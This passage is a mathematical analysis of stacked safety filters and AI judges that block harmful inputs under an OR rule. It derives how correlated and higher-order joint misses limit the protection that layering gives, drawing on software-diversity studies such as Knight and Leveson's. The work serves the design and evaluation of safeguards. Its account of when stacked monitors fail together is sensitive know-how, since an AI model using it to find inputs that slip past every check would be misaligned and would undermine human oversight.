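P and Q have the same average miss rate, ambiguity and average number of pairwise joint misses, but P lets through no harmful inputs and Q lets through 20. R looks slightly better than P on every measure of disagreement, with higher ambiguity and fewer pairwise joint misses, but it also lets through 20. A stack with P's average miss rate and ambiguity could let through any number of harmful inputs from 0 to 26.

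This happens because ambiguity is the same whether one or two of the three filters miss an input. If J filters miss it, the ambiguity is (J/3)(1 − J/3), which is 2/9 for both J = 1 and J = 2. The stack's advantage over its average member is the share of filters that it overrules, which is 1/3 for J = 1 but 2/3 for J = 2. P has many more inputs with J = 2. With only two filters, any disagreement means J = 1, so the problem doesn't arise.

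Algebra also rules out any other formula of this type. The average miss rate, the ambiguity and the average pairwise joint misses are all averages of expressions in J with no power higher than J². An expression that counts joint misses must equal 0 for J = 0, 1 and 2, and 1 for J = 3. A quadratic expression that is 0 at three points is 0 everywhere, so no combination of the three quantities can count joint misses. For a stack of M filters, the expression must be 0 at M points and 1 when all the filters miss, which requires a term in J to the power M.

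An exact formula exists for any number of filters if the overruled share D replaces ambiguity. The stack's miss rate is the average miss rate minus the average of D over harmful inputs, and its false alarm rate is the average false alarm rate plus the average of D over benign inputs. Disagreement on harmful inputs therefore never raises the stack's miss rate above the filters' average, however many filters there are. But computing D requires every filter's verdict on the same labelled inputs, and the joint misses can be counted directly from those verdicts, so the formula explains the joint miss rate but doesn't help predict it.

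Earlier, Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten diversity measures with ten ways of combining three classifiers on two benchmark data sets. Their only positive finding was that two measures correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of majority votes and of one probabilistic combining method. One of these measures was the double-fault measure, the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both wrong. Its average over pairs is the same for P and Q. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, also doubted that diversity measures are much use for building real ensembles. Wood and colleagues conjecture that pairwise measures may be fundamentally limited, because their own diversity term does not seem to reduce to pairwise comparisons. The example of P and Q shows such a limit for OR stacks of three or more filters.

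### The OR rule as a centroid

The centroid is the prediction that minimises the average loss relative to the members' predictions. For zero-one loss, it is the majority verdict. If the loss weights the two kinds of disagreement differently, other voting rules become centroids, including the OR rule.

Let a be the cost of overruling a filter's flag and b the cost of overruling a filter's pass. If K of M filters flag an input, the average cost is

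aK/M if the system passes the input,

b(M − K)/M if the system flags it.

Flagging is cheaper if aK > b(M − K). For the OR rule this must hold even when only one filter flags, so K = 1 and the condition becomes

a > (M − 1)b.

If the condition for blocking holds for K = 1, it also holds for every larger K. If no filter flags, passing carries no penalty, so the system passes the input. Apart from ties, the OR rule is therefore the centroid exactly when the penalty a for overruling a flag is more than M − 1 times the penalty b for overruling a pass. With three filters, a ratio a/b above 2 gives the OR rule, a ratio between 1/2 and 2 gives the majority vote, and a ratio below 1/2 means the system blocks only if all three flag. With ten filters, the OR rule requires a ratio above 9.

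How a and b relate to the costs of misses and false alarms depends on which verdict the definition treats as the truth. Domingos treats the members' verdicts as the truth and looks for the single verdict that best predicts them. Passing an input that a member flagged then counts as a miss, so the OR rule is the main prediction if a miss costs more than M − 1 false alarms. Wood and colleagues treat the combined verdict as the truth and judge the members against it. A member that flags an input the system passes has then raised a false alarm, and the OR rule would be the centroid only if false alarms cost more than misses. The two definitions agree for squared error and ordinary zero-one loss, because swapping the truth and the prediction doesn't change either loss. Domingos's definition is more natural for safety filters, because people choose the OR rule when they fear misses more than false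 alarms.

The OR rule has no label-free ambiguity decomposition, even though it is a centroid, because disagreement still lowers the loss on harmful inputs and raises it on benign ones. Weighting misses and false alarms differently changes only the size of these two effects. The condition on a and b is also a poor test of whether to use the rule. For two filters, it requires only that a miss be weighted more heavily than a false alarm. In the million prompts above, the stack has 90 fewer misses than an average single filter and about 4,000 more false alarms, so at these thresholds its total loss is lower only if a miss is weighted more than about 44 times as heavily as a false alarm. The centroid calculation treats every filter's verdict as equally credible and ignores how rare harmful prompts are.

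### Training filters to disagree

Disagreement on harmful inputs reduces joint misses, so training filters to disagree might help. Negative correlation learning (Liu and Yao, 1999) does this for averaged predictors by rewarding ambiguity with a weight κ. In *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling*, Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik (2020) extended the method to other smooth losses by weighting the squared distances by the curvature of the loss. They found that joint training worked best for small networks, but that larger networks should be trained more independently.

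Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, tested the two extremes on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained ensembles of three to ten networks either independently (κ = 0) or jointly on the ensemble's own loss (κ = 1). Independent training gave higher accuracy for all eight network designs, by about 4 to nearly 14 percentage points, although both kinds of ensemble were scored on their averaged predictions. For instance, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% with independent training and 62.7% with joint training.

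Jeffares and colleagues' explanation is that joint training rewards a worthless kind of disagreement, which they call learner collusion. If one network shifts its outputs up and another shifts its outputs down by the same amount, the ambiguity rises but the average stays the same. They looked for this on four tabular data sets with numerical targets. As κ approached 1, the ambiguity rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's own error. At κ = 1, constant shifts of this kind accounted for about half of the ambiguity. The networks had also come to depend on each other, so removing a few at random raised the ensemble's error far more than after independent training. On two standard sets of small images, jointly trained ensembles had a larger gap between training and test loss, a sign of overfitting.

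Jeffares and colleagues studied only averaged ensembles, but a simple example shows what such shifts would do to an OR stack. Suppose two identical filters have a threshold of 0.6 and score a harmful prompt 0.55 and a benign one 0.50, so both prompts pass. Then one filter adds 0.15 to all its scores and the other subtracts 0.15. The mean scores stay the same, but the ambiguity rises from 0 to 0.0225. The first filter now scores the harmful prompt 0.70 and the benign one 0.65, so the stack blocks both. The second filter never flags anything the first one passes.

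In general, if filters share a score s and differ only in constant shifts dᵢ, the OR rule flags an input when s exceeds τ minus the largest shift. The stack is then equivalent to a single filter with a lower threshold. It misses less and raises more false alarms, as the two-filter formulas predict, but a developer could get the same result by adjusting one filter's threshold. Averaging the scores would instead cancel out the shifts.

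Dependence between members is also worse for an OR stack. One member's errors can offset another's in an average, but nothing can cancel a false alarm under the OR rule, so a filter that is poor on its own harms the whole stack. Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training produced poor individual networks. Ambiguity also rewards differences between scores that change no verdict. For example, two filters that score a prompt 0.9 and 0.7 disagree under the training objective, but both flag the prompt if the threshold is 0.6.

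An objective suited to the OR rule would have to use the label, rewarding disagreement on harmful examples and penalising it on benign ones. *Classifier ensemble creation via false labelling* (2016) takes a similar approach for majority votes, with a training objective based on Brown and Kuncheva's split into individual error, good diversity and bad diversity. For two filters under the OR rule, the corresponding objective is the stack's error. If the filters pass a harmful example with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and decide independently given these probabilities, the expected error is p₁p₂, and its derivative with respect to p₂ is p₁. So when filter 1 catches the example with probability 0.98, filter 2 gets a fiftieth of the training signal it would get alone.

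This focuses each filter on the training examples that the other misses, as a developer of an OR stack would want. But filter 2 then learns little about the attacks that filter 1 handles well in training. If an attacker later gets past filter 1 with a new variant of such an attack, filter 2 may be less likely to catch it than an independently trained filter would be. The overfitting that Jeffares and colleagues observed makes this risk plausible, but their experiments averaged the predictions, so they can't establish how large the risk would be under the OR rule.

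## The covariance term when every filter must miss

The joint miss rate of two filters also contains a covariance. It is taken across harmful inputs with the filters held fixed, unlike the one in Ueda and Nakano's formula. It is positive if the two filters tend to miss the same inputs.

### The identity for two filters

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two filters, and let E[·] now stand for an average over harmful inputs. The indicator m₁ averages to p₁, m₂ averages to p₂, and their product averages to the joint miss rate. Multiplying out the definition of the covariance gives

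Cov(m₁, m₂) = E[(m₁ − p₁)(m₂ − p₂)] = E[m₁m₂] − p₁p₂,

so the joint miss rate is p₁p₂ plus the covariance. Because a miss indicator equals its own square, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The miss correlation φ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which turns the identity into

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the probability that both filters miss if their misses are independent, found by multiplying their miss rates. The second term, the covariance, is the error in that estimate. The identity is exact as long as both filters judge the same unaltered input.

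In the running example both miss rates are 0.1, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ. Independent misses (φ = 0) give 10 joint misses per 1,000, and each increase of 0.1 in φ adds nine, so φ = 0.3 gives 37.

### The range of φ

Two filters cannot jointly miss more inputs than the better of them misses alone. They can avoid joint misses altogether only if their miss rates add up to no more than 1. Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, give the bounds for any two variables that take the values 0 and 1:

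max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

In the running example, the number of joint misses can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100. With zero joint misses, φ = −0.01/0.09 ≈ −0.11. Filters with low miss rates cannot have a strongly negative φ, however different they are.

The upper bound limits φ as well. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate, setting the joint miss rate equal to p₁ and solving for φ gives

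φ_max = √[p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))].

The correlation φ between two filters' misses can reach 1 only if their miss rates are equal. Suppose filter A misses 5% of harmful inputs and filter B misses 20%. If B misses everything that A misses, adding B to A catches no additional harmful inputs, yet φ is only 0.46.

Two of the language-model judges that Yang tested show why the cap on φ matters. If "review" verdicts count as catches, one judge missed 8 of the 560 actions that a filter ought to block, and the other missed 59, including 6 of those 8. Their φ is 0.25, and the cap for these miss rates is about 0.35. Because φ alone understates the overlap, Yang also reports φ/φ_max.

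### Pairwise joint misses in an averaged verdict

Ueda and Nakano's formula has a close counterpart for miss indicators. On a harmful input, the verdict of filter i is 1 − mᵢ and the target is 1. If M filters average their verdicts, the error is m̄, the share of filters that miss the input, and the squared error is m̄². Expanding the square as for Ueda and Nakano's formula, with mᵢ² = mᵢ, and averaging over harmful inputs gives

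E[m̄²] = (1/M) p̄ + (1 − 1/M) q̄,

where p̄ is the average miss rate and q̄ is the average joint miss rate over all pairs of filters. Separating the covariances from the products of miss rates gives the familiar form,

E[m̄²] = p̄² + (1/M) var + (1 − 1/M) cov,

with variance and covariance over harmful inputs instead of training draws. The average miss rate p̄ takes the place of the bias.

As M grows, p̄/M goes to zero and the squared error approaches q̄. For filters with miss rates of 10% and φ = 0.3 in every pair, the squared error is 0.0685 with two filters, 0.043 with ten and 0.038 with a hundred. Averaging more filters cannot bring it below 0.037, the pairwise joint miss rate, which is also the entire miss rate of a two-filter OR stack. Adding filters to an OR stack can reduce its miss rate below q̄, because a harmful input gets through only if every pair of filters misses it. The stack's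 miss rate therefore never exceeds the lowest pairwise joint miss rate.

Pairwise joint error is also called the double-fault measure. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, call it the tandem loss and note that earlier papers used "joint error". They prove that the average of m̄² equals the expected tandem loss of two members drawn at random, where the same member may be drawn twice. A majority vote can be wrong only if at least half the members are wrong. In that case m̄² is at least 1/4, so the vote's error rate is at most four times the expected tandem loss. For the ten filters above, the vote's miss rate is therefore at most 17%. The simpler bound of twice the average miss rate gives 20%.

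These measures normally cover all inputs, so they include joint false alarms as well as joint misses. In the earlier example of a million prompts, two filters with independent misses jointly miss 10 harmful prompts and jointly flag 999 benign ones, so about 99% of their tandem loss comes from joint false alarms. The double-fault rate is a joint miss rate only when it is computed on harmful inputs alone.

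### How strongly correlation affects each system

If two unbiased predictors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the expected squared error of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance. This is 1 + ρ times the error they would have if they were uncorrelated, so a correlation of 0.3 makes the error 1.3 times as large, whatever the variance.

For two filters with the same miss rate p under the OR rule, dividing the identity by p² gives the corresponding ratio:

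joint miss rate / p² = 1 + φ(1 − p)/p.

The ratio rises steeply as p falls. The table compares the ratio when the filters' verdicts have a correlation of φ = 0.3 with the ratio when their scores have a correlation of 0.3. All the figures are invented, and the last column assumes that the scores on harmful inputs follow a joint normal distribution.

| Miss rate of each filter | Product of the miss rates | Joint miss rate at φ = 0.3 | Ratio to the product at φ = 0.3 | Ratio if the scores correlate at 0.3 |
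|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 32.5% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.307% | 30.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.030% | 301 | 15 |

For two filters that each have a miss rate of 50%, the OR rule is no more sensitive to correlation than averaging is. At a miss rate of 1%, a correlation (φ) of about 0.3 makes joint misses about 31 times as common as the product of the two miss rates. If each filter has miss rate p, a correlation of p/(1 − p) is enough to make joint misses twice as common as that product. This correlation is 0.11 for filters that miss 10% and about 0.01 for filters that miss 1%.

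The second filter's miss rate on the inputs that the first one misses is p + φ(1 − p), which approaches φ as p approaches zero. A φ of 0.3 between two very good filters therefore means that the second misses about 30% of the harmful inputs that get past the first, even if it misses only one in a thousand overall. Improving both filters from a miss rate of 10% to 1% would reduce joint misses a hundredfold if the misses were independent, but only about twelvefold if φ stays at 0.3.

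The value of φ may not stay fixed when the threshold changes. Wong and Ben Chaouch show that two correlated normal variables generally have a different correlation after each is converted to 0s and 1s at a threshold. In the last column of the table, φ is 0.13 when each filter misses 10% and only 0.05 when each misses 1%. As φ falls, the ratio for joint misses grows much more slowly, but it is still 5.6 at a miss rate of 1%, compared with 1.3 for the average of the same scores. A value of φ measured at one threshold is therefore a poor estimate of φ at another, and a correlation between scores is not a valid substitute for φ in the identity.

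Stacking can still be useful when the ratio is large. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. At miss rates of 1% and φ = 0.3, adding the second filter reduces the misses from 1% to about 0.3%. This is a threefold improvement, compared with the hundredfold improvement expected from multiplying the miss rates.

Two filters can also have a small φ even though their misses are dependent. Yang tried treating two filters as independent when the absolute value of φ was below 0.3, but rejected this standard because of one pair of judges. The pair met it with φ = 0.15, yet missed 5 actions together, when their separate miss rates would give only 1.4 expected joint misses under independence.

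### Third-order and higher terms

For three filters, write each miss indicator as mᵢ = pᵢ + dᵢ, where dᵢ is the deviation from that filter's miss rate and averages to zero. Multiplying the three indicators and averaging over harmful inputs removes every term that contains only one deviation. This leaves

joint miss rate = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁c₂₃ + p₂c₁₃ + p₃c₁₂ + E[d₁d₂d₃],

where cᵢⱼ is the covariance of the miss indicators of filters i and j. The last term is the third central moment. *Correlated fluctuations in strongly-coupled binary networks beyond equilibrium* (2015) uses the same expansion for networks whose units are either on or off.

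The third central moment accounts for the difference between stacks P and Q, which have the same average miss rate and the same average pairwise joint miss rate, although P lets through 0 of 1,000 harmful inputs and Q lets through 20. If the filters in each stack are interchangeable, every filter misses 8.67% of the inputs and every pair jointly misses 2.67%. The covariance of each pair is 0.0267 − 0.0867² = 0.0192, and φ is 0.24. The table shows what each part of the expansion contributes.

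| Joint misses per 1,000 harmful inputs | Stack P | Stack Q |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the miss rates | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Three covariance terms | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Third central moment | −5.63 | 14.37 |
| Total | 0 | 20 |

Without the last term, the miss rates and covariances give an estimate of 5.6 joint misses for each stack, which is too high for P and less than a third of the true number for Q.

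Zero correlation in every pair does not determine how many prompts all the filters miss. Suppose three filters each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and each pair jointly misses exactly 10, as independence predicts. Multiplying the three miss rates predicts that one prompt gets past all three. But the stack could let through none, or it could let through 10 if each pair misses the same 10 prompts, because the third filter then catches nothing that the first two both miss.

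The same thing can happen at higher orders. *Adversarial Estimation of Binary Configuration Probabilities under Sparse Dependence* (2024) describes four variables that each take the values +1 and −1, with the probability of any combination equal to

(1 + γ z₁z₂z₃z₄)/16,

where γ lies between −1 and 1. If +1 stands for a miss, each filter misses half of the harmful inputs, and any two or three of the filters are independent. Yet the probability that all four miss is (1 + γ)/16, which can be almost twice the independent value of 1/16 or close to zero. No test of pairs or triples would reveal this.

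A general formula, which R. R. Bahadur published in 1961, covers any number of filters. *Parametric families on large binary spaces* (2010) describes it as the independent product times a correction made up of higher-order correlations, and credits Paul Lazarsfeld with discovering it first. For the event that all M filters miss, it becomes

joint miss rate = p₁p₂⋯p_M × [1 + Σ φᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ φᵢⱼₖaᵢaⱼaₖ + …],

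where aᵢ = √[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]. The first sum covers all pairs of filters and the second all triples. The triple correlation φᵢⱼₖ is the third central moment divided by the three standard deviations, and the higher ones follow the same pattern.

Because of the weights aᵢ, low miss rates amplify higher-order correlations even more than pairwise ones. If every filter misses 10% of harmful inputs, the formula multiplies each pairwise correlation by 9 and each triple correlation by 27. At a 1% miss rate, these factors are 99 and about 985. The joint miss rate must stay between zero and the smallest individual miss rate, which limits the correlations, but a triple correlation that seems negligible can still dominate the result.

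Wong and Ben Chaouch prove that the averages of all products of the indicators, from single filters up to the whole group, determine the full pattern of misses, and add that miss rates and pairwise correlations alone generally do not. A stack of seven filters has 7 miss rates, 21 pairwise correlations and 99 higher-order correlations.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Joint miss rates are hard to compare between stacks whose filters differ in number and quality. Yang converts them into a number of independent layers. Let g be the geometric mean of the k filters' miss rates, which is the kth root of their product. Independent filters that each miss a share g would have a joint miss rate of g² for two layers, g³ for three and so on. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is the exponent n for which gⁿ equals the observed joint miss rate:

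n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln g.

In the running example, g is 0.1. If the misses are independent, n is ln 0.01 / ln 0.1 = 2, and if they overlap completely, n is 1. At φ = 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.037, so the pair is equivalent to n ≈ 1.4 independent filters. If the filters miss together less often than independent filters would, n exceeds 2.

Yang compares this to how ecologists express a community's diversity as the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. The effective number of layers, n, depends on the miss rates as well as on φ. If two filters with φ = 0.3 each miss 1% of harmful inputs instead of 10%, n falls from 1.43 to 1.26.

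Complete overlap gives n = 1 only if the miss rates are equal. Since the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest individual one,

n ≥ ln(smallest miss rate) / ln g.

Yang calls the right-hand side the floor. The next table compares two invented pairs of filters with the same geometric mean and joint miss rate.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates | 10% and 10% | 5% and 20% |
| Joint miss rate | 3.7% | 3.7% |
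| φ | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Floor | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Position between the floor and independence | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Share of one filter's misses that the other also misses (for pair 2, the better filter's) | 37% | 74% |

The two pairs have similar φ and a similar number of layers, n, but the second filter contributes far less in pair 2. The difference shows up in the position of n between the floor and independence, (n − floor)/(k − floor), which is 0 for complete overlap and 1 for independent misses. Yang reports the floor with every value of n for this reason. In one extreme case, a blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the harmful actions. Combined with each of the four judges, it gave 1.91 to 1.97 layers, close to the 2 that independent misses would give, but even complete overlap would have given 1.83 to 1.88.

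Reliability engineers have long used a different measure for redundant parts that can fail from a common cause, such as several pumps that share a power supply. This measure, the beta factor β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from the common cause. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, the model assumes that the common cause disables every component in the group, and it neglects independent failures that coincide. If each component fails at rate p, the joint failure rate is then βp.

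In the running example at φ = 0.3, the model gives β = 0.037/0.1 = 0.37, the share of one filter's misses that the other also misses. For independent filters it gives 0.1 instead of 0, because it counts chance coincidences as common-cause failures. This error is negligible for components that fail once in a hundred thousand operations, but not for filters that miss a tenth of harmful inputs. Yang also notes that β falls as the number of layers rises and doesn't measure how many layers a stack is equivalent to.

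The assumption that the common cause disables every filter is a greater problem in stacks of three or more. Each pair of filters in stacks P and Q has β = 26.7/86.7 = 0.31, so the model predicts 26.7 joint misses per 1,000 inputs for both stacks, the same as for two filters. The true numbers are 0 for P and 20 for Q. Reliability engineers also have models with separate parameters for failures of two, three or more components at once. These can distinguish P from Q, but they require data on how often each kind of failure happens.

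## Hard inputs and shared training data as separate sources of joint misses

Ueda and Nakano's covariance is taken over training draws, while the joint-miss covariance is taken over inputs. We can connect them by letting both the training and the input vary, so that a developer trains two filters and then a harmful input arrives. Both filters may miss it because it is hard for any filter of their kind, or because something in their shared training caused both to fail. These causes contribute separate terms to the joint miss rate and need different remedies.

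### The three terms

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain why a program can be given a probability of failure even though its faults are fixed. A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault, but nobody knows which inputs will arrive. The same is true of a filter with fixed weights and a fixed threshold. Before training, nobody knows exactly which filter the training process will produce either.

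Let θ₁(x) be the probability, over training draws, that process 1 produces a filter that misses the harmful input x. We call θ₁ the difficulty function of process 1, and define θ₂ the same way for process 2. If θ₁(x) = 0.05, about 5 in 100 filters from process 1 would miss x. Let c(x) be the covariance of the two filters' miss indicators at x, also over training draws. If the filters' training draws are independent, c(x) is zero. It is usually positive if they share training data, because neither filter has then trained on attacks absent from that data.

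At a fixed input, the probability that both filters miss is θ₁(x)θ₂(x) + c(x). Averaging over harmful inputs gives

expected joint miss rate = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂) + E[c],

where E and Cov now run over harmful inputs. This is an application of the law of total covariance, which splits a covariance into a part between inputs and a part within each input. The product E[θ₁]E[θ₂] multiplies the mean miss rates of the two processes. Cov(θ₁, θ₂) is the difficulty term, which is positive if the inputs that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other. E[c] is the shared-training term.

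In a hypothetical example, one process produces both filters. The miss rate θ(x) is 0.05 for 90% of harmful inputs and 0.6 for the other 10%, so the mean miss rate is 0.105. Shared training gives the two filters' miss indicators a correlation of 0.5 at every input, so c(x) = 0.5 × θ(x)(1 − θ(x)).

| Term | Joint misses per 10,000 harmful inputs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the mean miss rates | 110 | 110 |
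| Difficulty | 272 | 382 |
| Shared training | 334 | 716 |

If the filters missed independently, their joint miss rate would be 1.1%. Hard inputs alone raise it to 3.8%, and shared training data raises it to 7.2%. Someone who tested a single pair of filters would see only the combined rate. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap between language-model judges came from difficulty, because the estimate depended on the measure of difficulty used.

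The boundary between the two terms also depends on what the training process holds fixed. Suppose a labelling guide wrongly classes one kind of fraud as harmless. If every filter the process could produce relies on this guide, the mistake raises θ for prompts about that fraud and belongs to the difficulty term. If annotators write a new guide for each training draw and both filters use the same one, the mistake belongs to the shared-training term. Safeguards can also overlap without sharing training data because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note, they all operate on the same protected model. If that model is fixed, its weaknesses count as difficulty.

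### Independent programs that fail together

Software engineers derived the difficulty term when they studied multiversion programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, define θ(x) as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. They assume that the programs in a system are independent draws from this population. Then c(x) is zero, both programs have the same difficulty function, and

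expected joint failure rate = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

A variance cannot be negative, so on average two such programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if θ is the same for every input that can occur, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

Two similar coins illustrate the result. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the tosses are independent under either condition. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, more than 0.25. The excess of 0.01 is the variance of the two probabilities.

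The excess can be far larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, all the programs succeed on about 99% of inputs, and at most a tenth of them fail on any other input. The average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. Applying the formula to their figures gives a joint failure rate for two programs of about 6 in a million, roughly 145 times the rate if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee studied majority voting instead, and found that a failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs from this population, compared with five if failures were independent.

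These are averages over all the pairs that could be drawn from the population. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, just as a fair coin may land heads twice in a row. A developer who trains two filters and finds few joint misses may have been lucky, and retraining both by the same process could produce a pair with more joint misses.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

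Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that versions shared.

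They then ran all the versions on a million random test cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program. Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Their test statistic implies an expected count of about 126 under independence, which they rejected at the 99% confidence level. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

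Their counts also give a rough estimate of the difficulty term. An average pair of versions failed together on about 13 of the million tests, whereas multiplying the two versions' failure rates gives an average of about 0.4. If the 27 versions were independent draws from one population, the variance of θ would be roughly 13 in a million. But the versions were not entirely independent, because all the students received the same fifteen sets of debugging data, and when a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer.

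The overlap varied greatly between pairs, and separating the teams geographically did not prevent shared faults. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and version 20, from California, also failed on all of them. Version 24, also from California, failed on 260 tests, but no Virginia version failed on any of those.

A shared mistake did not always produce shared failures either. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but only eight tests caused more than one of them to fail. More than one programmer also forgot the case where three points lie on a straight line and form an angle of 180 degrees. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those tests. The failures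 of two filters with the same apparent weakness may therefore overlap almost completely or hardly at all, so an engineer has to compare their verdicts on the same inputs.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result applies to one application and may not extend to others. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines of code. But the experiment shows that highly reliable programs written by different people can fail together about ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

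### Filters from different processes

If two filters come from different processes, the difficulty term is a covariance instead of a variance, so it can be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in this way to teams that use different development methods. They showed that the teams' programs could in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached the same conclusion for redundant hardware, where the operating environment takes the place of the input.

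Suppose process A is the one in the example above and process B has the same two difficulty levels, but on different inputs. The next table shows the joint miss rate of one filter from each process, with independent training draws.

| Inputs that are hard for both processes | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same hard inputs) | 3.8% |
| 5% (half of the hard inputs in common) | 2.3% |
| 0% (different hard inputs) | 0.8% |

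The last figure is below the 1.1% expected if the filters missed inputs independently. The mean miss rate is 10.5% for both processes in every row, so choosing filters with different hard inputs can reduce joint misses without improving either filter.

Negative covariance may be hard to achieve in practice. In later work on the same models, Popov and Littlewood thought the covariance would probably not be negative.

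With independent training draws, a mixed pair has an expected joint miss rate no higher than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so θ_Aθ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B². The mixed pair can still have a higher joint miss rate than the better of the two same-process pairs. For example, if process B has the same hard inputs as A but misses them with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.1, the mixed pair has a joint miss rate of 5.3%, compared with 3.8% for two filters from A.

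### Shared tests and shared data

The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models both assume that two programs fail independently on any fixed input. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, show that this assumption generally does not hold if developers debug both programs with the same set of tests. In their basic model, testing detects every failure that occurs, and programmers repair the underlying faults perfectly. Let ξ(x, T) be the probability that a randomly chosen program still fails on x after testing with test suite T. The difficulty θ(x) after testing is the average of ξ(x, T) over the suites that testers might have drawn.

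With separate suites, the probability that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². With a shared suite it is the average of ξ(x, T)² over suites, which equals θ(x)² plus the variance of ξ(x, T). Averaging over inputs gives

expected joint failure rate = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) + E[Var_T(ξ)],

where Var_T is the variance over test suites. The last part is the shared-training term for two programs from one process, with the test suite as the only thing they share.

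A shared training set also makes filters more likely to miss the same input. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the training sets a developer might collect contain one kind of attack. A filter misses a new example of it with probability 0.1 if its training set contains the attack and 0.9 if not, so the average miss probability θ is 0.5. Two filters with separate training sets both miss the example with probability 0.25. If they share a training set but have independent seeds, the probability is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41. The covariance c(x) is then 0.16, and the correlation between the miss indicators is 0.64.

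Popov and Littlewood suggest that their method can describe anything the teams share, such as a clarification or a wrong instruction sent to all of them. For programs from different processes, the variance over test suites becomes a covariance. This could in principle be negative, in which case a shared suite would lead to fewer joint failures. They do not know how realistic a negative covariance is.

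They also analyse back-to-back testing, in which engineers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate only when the outputs differ. Engineers therefore don't need to know the correct answer in advance, but they miss any failure in which both programs give the same wrong output. In the worst case, where all joint failures are identical, back-to-back testing makes each program more reliable without improving the system at all.

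When two filters both miss an input, they both pass it, so reviewing their disagreements can't directly reveal the joint miss. Suppose that, in the running example with independent misses, engineers review every disagreement and correct only those errors. Each filter then misses 10 prompts instead of 100, but both miss the same 10, so the joint miss rate stays at 1% and φ rises from 0 to 1. Retraining may also teach a filter to recognise prompts that resemble the corrected ones, which could remove some joint misses.

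### Bias, variance and covariance at a fixed input

The terms correspond closely to those in Ueda and Nakano's formula. For a harmful input the target is 1, and a filter's verdict is 1 for a flag and 0 for a miss. The average verdict over training draws is 1 − θ(x), so at a fixed input

- the bias is −θ(x);
- the variance is θ(x)(1 − θ(x));
- the covariance of two filters is c(x).

For two filters produced by the same process, the probability of a joint miss at x is bias² + covariance. This equals the limit that Ueda and Nakano's formula gives for the average of a large ensemble. If the filters come from different processes, the product of their biases replaces bias².

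Averaging the squared bias over inputs gives (E[θ])² + Var(θ), where the difficulty term, Var(θ), is the variance of the bias across inputs. The shared-training term is Ueda and Nakano's covariance, averaged over inputs. Brown and colleagues note that their formula allows two members to have identical or different training data. Training two filters on separate data can reduce the covariance but does not remove the bias.

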